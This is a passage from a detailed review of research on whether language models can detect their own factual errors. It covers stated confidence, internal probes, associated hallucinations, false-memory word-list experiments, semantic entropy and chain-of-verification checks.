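These last figures show how well one of the model's judgements predicts another, and two judgements can share the same mistake. The model rejected wrong answers far more often than correct ones, which is better evidence that it really evaluates its answers. Its improvement on a second attempt is further evidence, since accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% even though the model never chose tokens at random. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Only about a third of the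 changed answers were right, and neither the model's stated confidence nor its verdict predicted which ones. The hidden state at the line break predicted this slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.61).

The model was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own. On a measure of sensitivity where 0 is chance, it scored 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 when the researchers supplied plausible wrong answers, and 5.08 when they supplied unrelated ones. This makes sense if the model judges an answer using much of the same knowledge it used to produce one, because its own errors are the wrong answers which that knowledge supports best. Qwen 2.5 7B could also catch some of its own errors, with a sensitivity of 1.63.

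### Confidence in whatever the model said

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found a mechanism that distinguishes much less well between right and wrong answers in two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model got a question wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one before asking for the rating. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers over low ones by comparing their logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities.

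They then selected the questions where inserting the correct answer made the model much less confident, and looked for the components that caused the drop. In Qwen2.5-3B, these were mostly MLP components in layers 24 to 35. Eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the other two sets.

Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements in Qwen2.5-3B to find out what these components respond to. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

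| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated words of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The model's confidence depended mainly on whether the answer was the one it had given. A correct answer that it had not given reduced its preference for high ratings about as much as a wrong or even absurd one did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mechanism raises confidence in what the model said, largely regardless of whether it is true.

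This conclusion applies only to the questions the researchers selected. In other cases, inserting the correct answer made the model more confident. The same analysis of those cases identified ten most important components, none of which were among the ten found for the selected questions. The model may therefore have another mechanism that does respond to correctness, and the study does not show how much each mechanism contributes to an ordinary confidence rating.

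Weakening the components reduced the models' overconfidence. On questions about lesser-known facts, the best settings cut the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama-3.2-3B. This confirms that the components push ratings up. But the new ratings may not separate right answers from wrong ones any better, since calibration can improve without that.

The results do not clearly support the readout account either. The components that raise confidence overlap little with those that retrieve the answer, so the rating seems to come from a separate process. In these cases, that process mostly produces high confidence in the answer.

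### Small models that are nearly always sure

Many small models give almost the same confidence rating to every answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families to answer 524 TriviaQA questions and state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 92% of the ratings were 95% or higher. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a rating below 50%. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68, and it depended on the few ratings that were not near the maximum.

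Log-probability hardly predicted these ratings, but the ratings barely varied, so any signal would have had little variation to predict. The result is weak support for the evaluation account.

A model can have information about its errors even when its stated confidence has a low AUROC. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several signals in Gemma 3 4B on the same 1,000 questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, and nearly 98% of the ratings were at the ceiling. The spread of the probabilities for the first token had an AUROC of 0.70, and a probe of the hidden state at the end of the answer reached 0.84.

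Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence that matched how many of ten sampled answers to a question were correct. The planned version of the training failed because it left out the questions the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the examples had high confidence as the target. In a second, unplanned attempt that included those questions, the AUROC rose to 0.77 on new questions, but the ratings became almost all 5% or 95%, and the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Training on shuffled confidence values did not produce a similar rise in AUROC.

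Cacioli sees this as evidence that the model already had the information but did not express it. That is plausible, since the probe could detect the information before any training. But the training used the correct answers, so it may also have taught the model more about which questions it tends to get wrong.

A model can state high confidence even when its token probabilities show clear uncertainty. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main instruction-tuned models got only 16% to 29% of a set of hard ten-option questions right. Each model's calibration error was 0.29 to 0.58 larger for stated confidence than for token probability. In the worst cases, the model spread its probability over many first tokens but still expressed high confidence.

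### Model, prompt or measure

Gemma 3 27B gave varied confidence ratings, while much smaller models gave ratings near the maximum. The difference may be due to model size or to the different ways the researchers asked for confidence.

| Study | Model | When it rated its answer | Scale | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | In a separate prompt | Ten categories | 0.71 |
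| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | In a separate prompt | 0–100 | 0.73 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | In a separate prompt | Ten categories | 0.65 |
| Cacioli | Seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters | In the same reply | 0–100 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Cacioli | Gemma 3 4B | In the same reply | Percentage | 0.55 |

Several of these studies used Qwen 2.5 7B, which makes it the most useful comparison. When Kumaran and colleagues had it rate its TriviaQA answers in a separate prompt, its calibration error was only 0.06. In Cacioli's test, also on TriviaQA, it was one of the models that mostly gave ratings near the maximum. Zhao and colleagues also asked for the rating in a second step, but their questions covered less well-known facts, and its calibration error was 0.65. The same model can seem well calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on the prompt and the questions.

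In Cacioli's study, five of the seven models got less than 5% of the questions right when asked to rate their confidence using ten categories, although they scored between 59% and 76% when asked for a percentage. The ten-category prompt told them to rate "the answer above" before they had given one, and to leave out any explanation, so the models may have treated the rating as the whole task. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model an answer first.

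Two other studies suggest that a model's stated confidence depends on both the prompt and the model. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that the hidden states of the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B contained information about both its accuracy and its stated confidence, but in nearly unrelated directions. When a single prompt asked the model to solve a problem and rate its confidence, the relation between directions for accuracy and confidence went from weakly positive (0.26) to negative (−0.63). In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), larger models' confidence ratings stayed more consistent than smaller models' when the researchers reworded the request.

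The remaining possibility is that the measure itself is responsible, at least when researchers compare stated confidence with token probability. Kim and Kang (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when calculating its token probability.

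Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.57 when measured after a bare question and 0.76 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both comparisons, so it was better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. Switching prompts clearly changed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Token probability also depended on the surrounding text in larger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B.

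Simply asking for a short guess removed most of the advantage that stated confidence had after a bare question, so most of the difference came from the instructions. This is probably because a model might answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a short answer improbable even if the model has learned it well. The score would then partly reflect whether the answer has the expected form. This is another way the score resembles fluency, which can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

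This problem doesn't explain the results from Gemma 3 27B, because Kumaran and colleagues took their log-probabilities from the prompt that had produced the answers, where Kim and Kang found them most informative. It also doesn't explain why small models keep stating 95% confidence or more, because those ratings don't depend on how researchers calculate token probability. The prompt clearly accounts for part of the difference, and size probably accounts for some of the rest, but none of these studies varied model size while keeping the prompt and questions the same.

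Kim and Kang also gave the five models answers to rate, without telling them where the answers came from. Correct answers received only 0.06 more confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than wrong answers that another model had given to the same question. In 22% of these pairs, the wrong answer got the higher rating. Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. On TriviaQA, confidence in two correct forms of the same answer differed by 0.11 on average, and the models gave higher ratings to the form closer to the wording they would have used.

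The models did give lower ratings to answers that didn't fit the question. Answers taken from unrelated questions averaged only 0.18. This suggests that the models judge answers mainly by plausibility, which can catch an answer that doesn't suit the question but is a weak guide when the wrong answer is plausible too. On questions they had got wrong, the models gave their own answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

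## False answers that follow strong associations

The signals in the last two sections work best when a model produces wrong answers differently from right ones, for example because a name is unfamiliar. An error is hardest to catch when the model produces it the same way as a right answer, as when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together.

Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination, a false answer that a model produces through a strong learned association with the subject. In an unassociated hallucination, the model relies on little or nothing it has learned about the subject. For example, it might say that an obscure person called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, a plausible guess. They hypothesize that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is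 true. If so, it should be possible to detect the Portland error from hidden states, but not the Chicago one.

Their own example of a correct answer shows how easy this mistake is to make. They say that Obama studied in Chicago, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and later taught law in Chicago.

### Sorting answers by blocking the name

Obama and Chicago only illustrate the idea. In the experiment, Cheang and colleagues asked two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, for 12,293 facts about people: who their father, mother or spouse was, or when they were born. They first marked each answer right or wrong. To find out how much each wrong answer depended on the person's name, they blocked attention from the name, so that information about the person could not reach the position where the model predicts the answer. They then measured how much the model's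 probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

*P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after the block, and *M* is their average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the block changes nothing, JS is 0. Suppose "Chicago" and "Honolulu" are the only possible answers. JS is 0.28 bits if the block lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 20%, but 0.01 bits if the probability falls only to 70%.

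Cheang and colleagues classed wrong answers as associated if their divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated, but the share was much higher for well-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most views, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so about three in ten errors were associated. Users may ask about these people most, and a signal for unfamiliar names would not flag the errors because the names are familiar to the model.

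### How the errors look inside the model

Cheang and colleagues then disturbed each of the three steps of factual recall in turn. The parts of LLaMA that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors, but much less for unassociated ones.

They also compared the hidden states from which the model predicts its answer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. In early layers, states within each category were very similar (about 0.9). By layer 25, similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. This is probably because information about a particular person makes the states differ, and when little of it arrives, the states still mostly reflect the wording of the question, which is the same for everyone.

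A probe can therefore learn to recognize when a model has retrieved little. Learning to recognize when it has retrieved the wrong thing is much harder, because the model's internal states in those cases vary as much as they do when it answers correctly. The table shows how well several signals separated each type of error from correct answers, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
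|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe of attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe of the hidden state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Token probability did not help detect associated errors. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed worked slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.62 for LLaMA's associated errors, compared with 0.84 for its unassociated ones.

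A signal's overall AUROC depends on the mixture of errors. For a score that needs no training, such as token probability, it is the average of the AUROCs for the two types of error, weighted by how common each type is. In LLaMA's case, 16% of errors were associated, so the overall AUROC is 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.80. If half the errors were associated, it would be about 0.68. A signal can therefore do better on a test made up mostly of questions about obscure people than it would on questions about famous ones.

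### Training a model to refuse

If a model cannot distinguish its associated errors from its correct answers, training it to refuse questions it would get wrong should not help much. Cheang and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions it had got wrong and answer 1,000 it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that type, compared with only 33% when it was trained and tested on associated errors.

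The model trained on unassociated errors was no more likely to refuse questions that had led to associated errors (28%) than questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). The training did change the model's behaviour, so control was not the main obstacle. The model seems to have lacked a signal that distinguished associated errors from correct answers.

### How far the result goes

Both models are small by late-2026 standards, and the questions covered only four kinds of fact. Cheang and colleagues also did not test the models' stated confidence, which may depend on a separate evaluation of the answer.

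Part of the result also follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed errors as associated when blocking attention from the name had a large effect, so it is to be expected that these errors depend on attention to the name. They acknowledge this, and point out that disturbing the hidden states at the name and at the last position gave the same pattern. This evidence is useful but not fully independent, because what reaches the last position depends on attention to the name. The cutoff for a large effect is also somewhat arbitrary, since errors just above and below it get different labels but hardly differ.

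The best probe still separated LLaMA's associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.69, so the hidden states for the two differ. The experiment is good evidence that such errors are much harder to detect from these signals, but it doesn't show that detection is impossible.

### Comparison with the human illusion

The results resemble those from the DRM word lists. Roediger and McDermott's students could easily tell studied words from unrelated ones, but not from the critical lures. In both cases the signal mostly reflects how strong an association is, so it fails when a false answer is strongly associated too.

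The errors themselves are less alike. The students falsely remembered a word nobody had said. When a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, its training text did mention the two names together, but the model gets the relation between them wrong. This mistake is closer to those in Kelley and Lindsay's experiment, where people had recently read a related wrong answer. The students also judged their own memories, whereas Cheang and colleagues calculated the scores from outside the model.

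### Giving the word lists to models

Researchers have also given DRM lists to language models directly. Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open-weight models. They put 12 word lists in the first message of a conversation, then asked about 168 words one at a time. They repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt and did not ask the models to reason first. They concluded that the larger models are not susceptible to the illusion as people are.

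In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) mainly tested GPT-4.1. They gave it 120 words from eight lists, sometimes followed by a few arithmetic problems, and then tested it on 48 words. They concluded that language models, like people, are susceptible to false memories of related words.

| Model | Studied words accepted | Critical lures accepted | Other unstudied words accepted |
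|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 11.4% | 5.3% |

The last row comes from Cao and colleagues, and the others come from de Langis and colleagues. Gemma 2 9B shows the clearest DRM illusion. Qwen2 7B accepted the most lures, but it accepted other unstudied words just as often, which shows a general tendency to answer yes rather than a DRM illusion.

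The studies' conclusions differ more than their data do. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 accepted lures more often than other unstudied words. De Langis and colleagues instead compared their models with people, who accepted 70% of the lures in an earlier study with the same lists. By that standard, GPT-4.1 is nearly immune too. Its AUROC for telling studied words from lures, calculated from yes-or-no answers alone, is 0.94, compared with 0.51 for Roediger and McDermott's students. Cao and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and both rejected every lure.

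Differences in method could explain some of the remaining gap. Cao and colleagues told the models to act as participants in a memory experiment, which might encourage a model to imitate human errors, especially if its training text described this famous experiment. However, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B made no such errors with the same prompt. De Langis and colleagues found that, across their five tasks, rewording the prompt sometimes reversed which of two models did better. With results from only a few models and different prompts, it is hard to say why GPT-4.1 accepted more lures than some open-weight models did.

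### Why access to the list protects models

Both studies left the word lists in context, so the models could look back at them. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without that access. It used Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, which carry information forward in two ways. Attention keeps a separate record for each earlier token, while a recurrent state compresses everything so far into a fixed amount of space.

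The researchers gave the models a list containing *bed*, *rest* and *pillow*, then erased either the attention record or the recurrent state before asking whether *sleep* had been on the list. With only the attention record, both models correctly answered no. With only the recurrent state, they often answered yes, although they rarely did so for unrelated words. The recurrent state seems to preserve the general meaning of the list but not which words were on it. In other tests, models with only the recurrent state could not retrieve any exact item from the context.

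This resembles fuzzy-trace theory's distinction between memory for exact words and memory for general meaning. Afendulev and colleagues caution that a model does not normally run with one record erased, so the disruption may cause some of the effect. The low rate of yes answers for unrelated words suggests that disruption alone does not make the models answer yes to everything.

The recurrent state also led the models to accept *sunlight* as a word from the list, when only its parts had appeared there, in *sunflower* and *moonlight*.

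Errors of this kind can occur even when a model has its whole context available. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 study 980 pairs of made-up objects and locations. Some objects appeared with only one location and others with as many as 20. The test mixed studied pairs with new pairings of the same objects and locations. For each pair, the researchers calculated:

evidence = log [P(old) / P(new)]

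A value above zero means "old" is the model's more probable answer. By this measure, GPT-4.1 accepted at least 97% of studied pairs whether their objects had one location or 20. But it accepted 17% of the new pairings when each object had one location and 53% when each had 20. The average value for the new pairings rose from −4.7 to about 0.

False acceptances also rose from 13% in the first 280 questions to 65% in the last 280. By then the context also contained all the earlier test questions, which had mentioned the same objects and locations. In people, rejecting a new pairing of familiar items often requires recalling the original pair. GPT-4.1 still had the original pairs in its context, but the familiarity of the parts often influenced its answers more. The DRM lists may be easier for a model because it only has to check whether a single word is present.

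### When similar meanings are mistaken for a memory

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested for the DRM illusion using a model's numerical representations of words rather than its answers to questions. They used BGE-large, an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 1,024 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They encoded the words from 24 DRM lists and counted a word as remembered if its cosine similarity to the studied words reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.82, 58% of the critical lures counted as remembered, and no unrelated words did. They compare this with a human rate of about 55%, and suggest that false memories arise in any system that organises information by meaning and retrieves it by similarity.

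The result shows that lures are close in meaning to the words on their lists. That is unsurprising, since Deese's method chooses the words for their association with the lure, but it may help explain why lures are hard to reject. It doesn't show that the model has a false memory, because BGE-large did not output a claim that any word was on a list. Barman and colleagues set the threshold for a "yes", and fewer lures would have counted if they had set it higher. They describe the value they used, 0.82, as a convention with no special theoretical status.

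The percentage also depends on the embedding model. In *The Price of Meaning* (2026), a system using a different model, MiniLM, accepted only 21% of the lures at the same threshold. This gap suggests that the 58% is not a general consequence of organising words by meaning.

The match with people is also less close than it looks. The 55% figure comes from a recall test, in which Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down the lures themselves. Accepting a word that someone else supplies is more like recognition, and when the students had already tried to recall the lists, they said that 81% of the lures had been on them.

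Whether a system reports remembering a word depends on a decision process as well as on similarity. A program that stored the list could check for an exact match and reject every lure, however similar its meaning. *The Price of Meaning* therefore describes false recall as inevitable in the geometry but possible to override in behaviour. The language models that rejected *sleep* probably also represent it as close in meaning to *bed* and *rest*, but they could check the list.

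### What probes pick up

A probe's high AUROC can be misleading for a similar reason, because the probe may be detecting something that only tends to accompany errors. False answers that follow strong associations expose one such case, in which a probe that seems to detect falsehood is mostly detecting weak recall. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that the wording of some test sets gives away the answer, which is a simpler problem.

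Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on six sets of questions, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. In four of the sets, the model does not write its own answer but is given text containing correct and false answers. The false ones often differ in style. To measure how much these differences matter, they built a score that compares only the words in the answers and uses no language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on the other three.

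They also tested their own probe, DRIFT, which measures how hidden states change between the upper layers. On HaluEval, its AUROC was 0.96 with the supplied answers but only 0.62 with answers the model wrote itself. Most of the probe's apparent ability to detect hallucinations therefore came from the way the test presented the answers.

Some probes did well on answers that the model had generated. On HaluBench, DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both reached an AUROC of 0.91, and they averaged 0.88 across 12 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Wording may explain part of this success too, because the results table gives the word-based score 0.77 on HaluBench, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu elsewhere describe it as near chance there. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, both probes were no better than guessing.

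A probe that detected falsehood in general should also work on questions unlike those it trained on. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench and tested it on the other five datasets, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.60. The probe had probably learned mostly what errors look like in HaluBench.

Cheang and colleagues avoided the problem of supplied answers by having their models write their own. Their finding is a separate reason for caution, because even without clues in the wording, a probe may be detecting weak recall, which identifies only some errors.

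### Uncertainty and error

A probe might also detect that a model is uncertain, which is not the same as detecting that it is wrong. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate the two in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used multiple-choice questions with four options, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for them:

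H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, *H* is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 1.39 if it gives all four equal probability. Patel and colleagues called the lowest quarter of scores confident and the highest quarter uncertain, and left out the middle half. They then looked for three types of feature using sparse autoencoders, which Ferrando and colleagues had used to find features for known and unknown names.

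| Type of feature | When it is more active | Number found in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | On uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones | 700 |
| Incorrectness | On confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones | 255 |
| Mixed | In both comparisons | 102 |

The incorrectness features are the most relevant here because measures of uncertainty miss confident wrong answers. But a classifier that used these features to predict whether an answer was correct did little better than guessing, and switching them off one at a time had almost no effect on accuracy. By contrast, switching off a single uncertainty feature could lower Llama's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

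The mixed features were the best predictors. Three of them, from one middle layer, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.81 for entropy. When Patel and colleagues used these three features to decide which questions Llama should answer, it answered 53% of the questions and got 81% of those right, compared with 62% when it answered every question.

Switching off 55 of the mixed features raised Llama's accuracy slightly, from 61.9% to 63.0%, and cut its average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. A model that puts about 96% of its probability on one option has an entropy of 0.21, but Llama still got 37% of the questions wrong, so the change must have made many of its errors more confident. Patel and colleagues conclude that these features harm the model's answers, but the uncertainty they added was probably also a useful warning of errors.

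The evidence that the incorrectness features do nothing has two weaknesses. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some incorrectness features may have qualified by chance, which would also explain why they predict so little. The classification also depended on how the questions were divided. When the researchers split them at the median entropy instead of comparing the top and bottom quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that category, and most of the others were reclassified as mixed.

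The AUROC of 0.79 for the mixed features covers all the questions, including many on which Llama was visibly unsure, so it could come mainly from catching uncertain errors. An AUROC calculated using only the answers the model was confident about would be a better test for errors like "Chicago".

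## Checking an answer by asking more questions about it

The signals so far come from one question and its answer. Researchers can gather more evidence by asking the model further questions about its answer. A person who doubts a memory similarly searches for details that should go with it or anything that contradicts it. Many of these checks need only the model's text, so they also work on models whose hidden states and token probabilities are private.

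### Asking who wrote an invented paper

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tried this on references to books and papers. They reasoned that a model that has learned about a real paper should usually be able to name its authors. If the model has invented the title, it has no authors to recall and will probably make up different ones each time it is asked. The idea comes from advice that detectives should interview people separately and ask open questions.

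Researchers had six models suggest 1,000 computer science titles each, and counted a title as invented if a Bing search found no match for it. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and their judgments matched the Bing results on at least 99. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of Llama 2) had invented between 59.6% and 76.7%. These rates are out of date, but the test is still a clear example of the method.

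The researchers questioned each model in two ways:

- **Direct questions** ask whether the paper exists. The model answers ten times, and the score is the share of replies that contain "yes".
- **Indirect questions** ask who the authors are. The model answers three times in separate conversations, so it can't see its earlier replies. It then estimates how much each pair of author lists overlaps, and the score is the average.

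The table shows how the indirect score works. The first row shows what one would expect for a famous textbook, and the other rows use replies that Agrawal and colleagues published. The third row assumes that the reply that differed named none of the people listed in the other two.

| Title | Authors named in three replies | Overlap of the three pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (real) | Russell and Norvig every time | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |
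| *Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey* (invented) | Three lists with no name in common | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization* (invented) | John W. Tukey twice | 100%, 0%, 0% | 33% |
| *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* (invented) | Hillier and Lieberman every time | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |

The last title gets a perfect score because Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The invented title is similar enough that the model gives their names every time, much as in an associated hallucination.

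For GPT-4, indirect questions separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.887 for the best wording of the direct question. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. Combining both kinds of question gave the best result for every model, although no method worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models.

Indirect questioning resembles the distinctiveness heuristic, because it rejects a title when an expected detail is missing. But a person who can't recall an author usually notices the gap. The models tended to give names anyway, so the gap was apparent only when someone compared several replies.

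As with people, a missing detail is weak evidence of a false recollection when the detail is hard to recall. A model may have learned the title of an obscure paper without learning who wrote it, and the test will then wrongly count the title as invented.

### Measuring agreement in meaning

A simpler check is to ask the original question several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the exact words would not work well, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations, therefore compares meanings. It has three steps:

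1. The model answers the question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) used ten answers, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used five.
2. A second model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other.
3. The researchers calculate the entropy of the groups, with the formula that Patel and colleagues used for multiple-choice options. Here *p* is the probability of each group.

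If the five answers are weighted equally and the entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, it is 0 when all five mean the same thing, 0.67 when three are Paris and two are Lyon, and 1.61 when all five differ in meaning.

The method takes a lot of computation because the second model compares every pair of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 90 comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that needs 41% fewer answers, on average, for the same performance. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a comparison that takes less computation, grouping answers whose numerical representations are similar enough.

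Semantic entropy measures how reliably the same answer comes back. It doesn't look for a missing detail, as the distinctiveness heuristic does, or for a conflicting fact, as recall-to-reject does. That makes it closer to retrieval fluency, and it can fail for the same reason, when something other than truth makes an answer come easily.

### When the same error comes back every time

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95. Five samples will all contain that answer 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and in those cases the entropy will be 0. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.5, all five will contain it only 3% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at exposing errors the model makes only some of the time, but when the model repeats an error nearly every time, taking more samples mostly confirms that the answer is stable.

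*The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception from its training text tends to repeat it. Wrong answers varied slightly more than correct ones, with an average entropy of 0.115 compared with 0.060. But semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes of hidden states.

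Rewording the question is a stronger test than repeating it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked models each question in 30 different wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. They sorted the questions that a model first got wrong into three groups:

- If any version of the question produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.
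- If no version did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation.
- If no version did, but the model expressed doubt at least once, they counted the case as uncertainty and not as a hallucination.

In a semantic illusion, the model can produce the right answer but may not do so often. For a typical question in this group, only 17% of the wordings produced the right answer from the Gemma model and 13% from the Llama model, so choosing the most frequent answer would often still give the wrong one. Confabulations need not give the same wrong answer each time, so measuring agreement may still catch some of them. The labels also depend on which wordings the researchers tried, since one more might have produced the right answer to a question labeled a confabulation.

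Kim and colleagues then retested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The detection methods gave higher scores to answers where the model expressed uncertainty than to confident errors, and they struggled most with confabulations. Of 91 hallucination papers from five major conferences, only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Some of the success such papers report may come from flagging answers where the model had already said it was unsure.

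In a long reply, an early error can also make later ones more consistent. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long replies from Qwen3 models against the web. In the models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first one in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims (10,900 against 2,858). This is probably because the model continues from the first false claim as if it were true. A check based on agreement is therefore more likely to catch the first error than the ones that follow.

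### Looking for a conflicting fact

Another approach is to break an answer into claims and question the model about each. In chain of verification, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2023, the model does this for itself:

1. It writes a draft answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions separately, preferably without the draft in its context.
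4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

Suppose a model includes Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago. The two answers conflict, so the model can remove Clinton from the list. This resembles recall-to-reject, since the model retrieves a fact that contradicts the candidate answer. Leaving the draft out of the context helps because a model that can see its earlier claim may repeat it.

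The method can work only if the narrower question brings out information that the original question did not. A model that wrongly gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace may well repeat the error when asked for the same fact in a verification question.

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, tested a shorter version of this check. Each model paraphrased true sentences, then changed one key phrase in each to make a false version. In a sentence about Paul Mounsey, for example, "a musician from Scotland" became "a musician from Ireland". The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation, either immediately or after reasoning through its parts. In the published example, the model's reasoning includes the fact that Mounsey is Scottish, which rules out the false version.

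| Model | False sentences caught, immediate answer | False sentences caught, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% |

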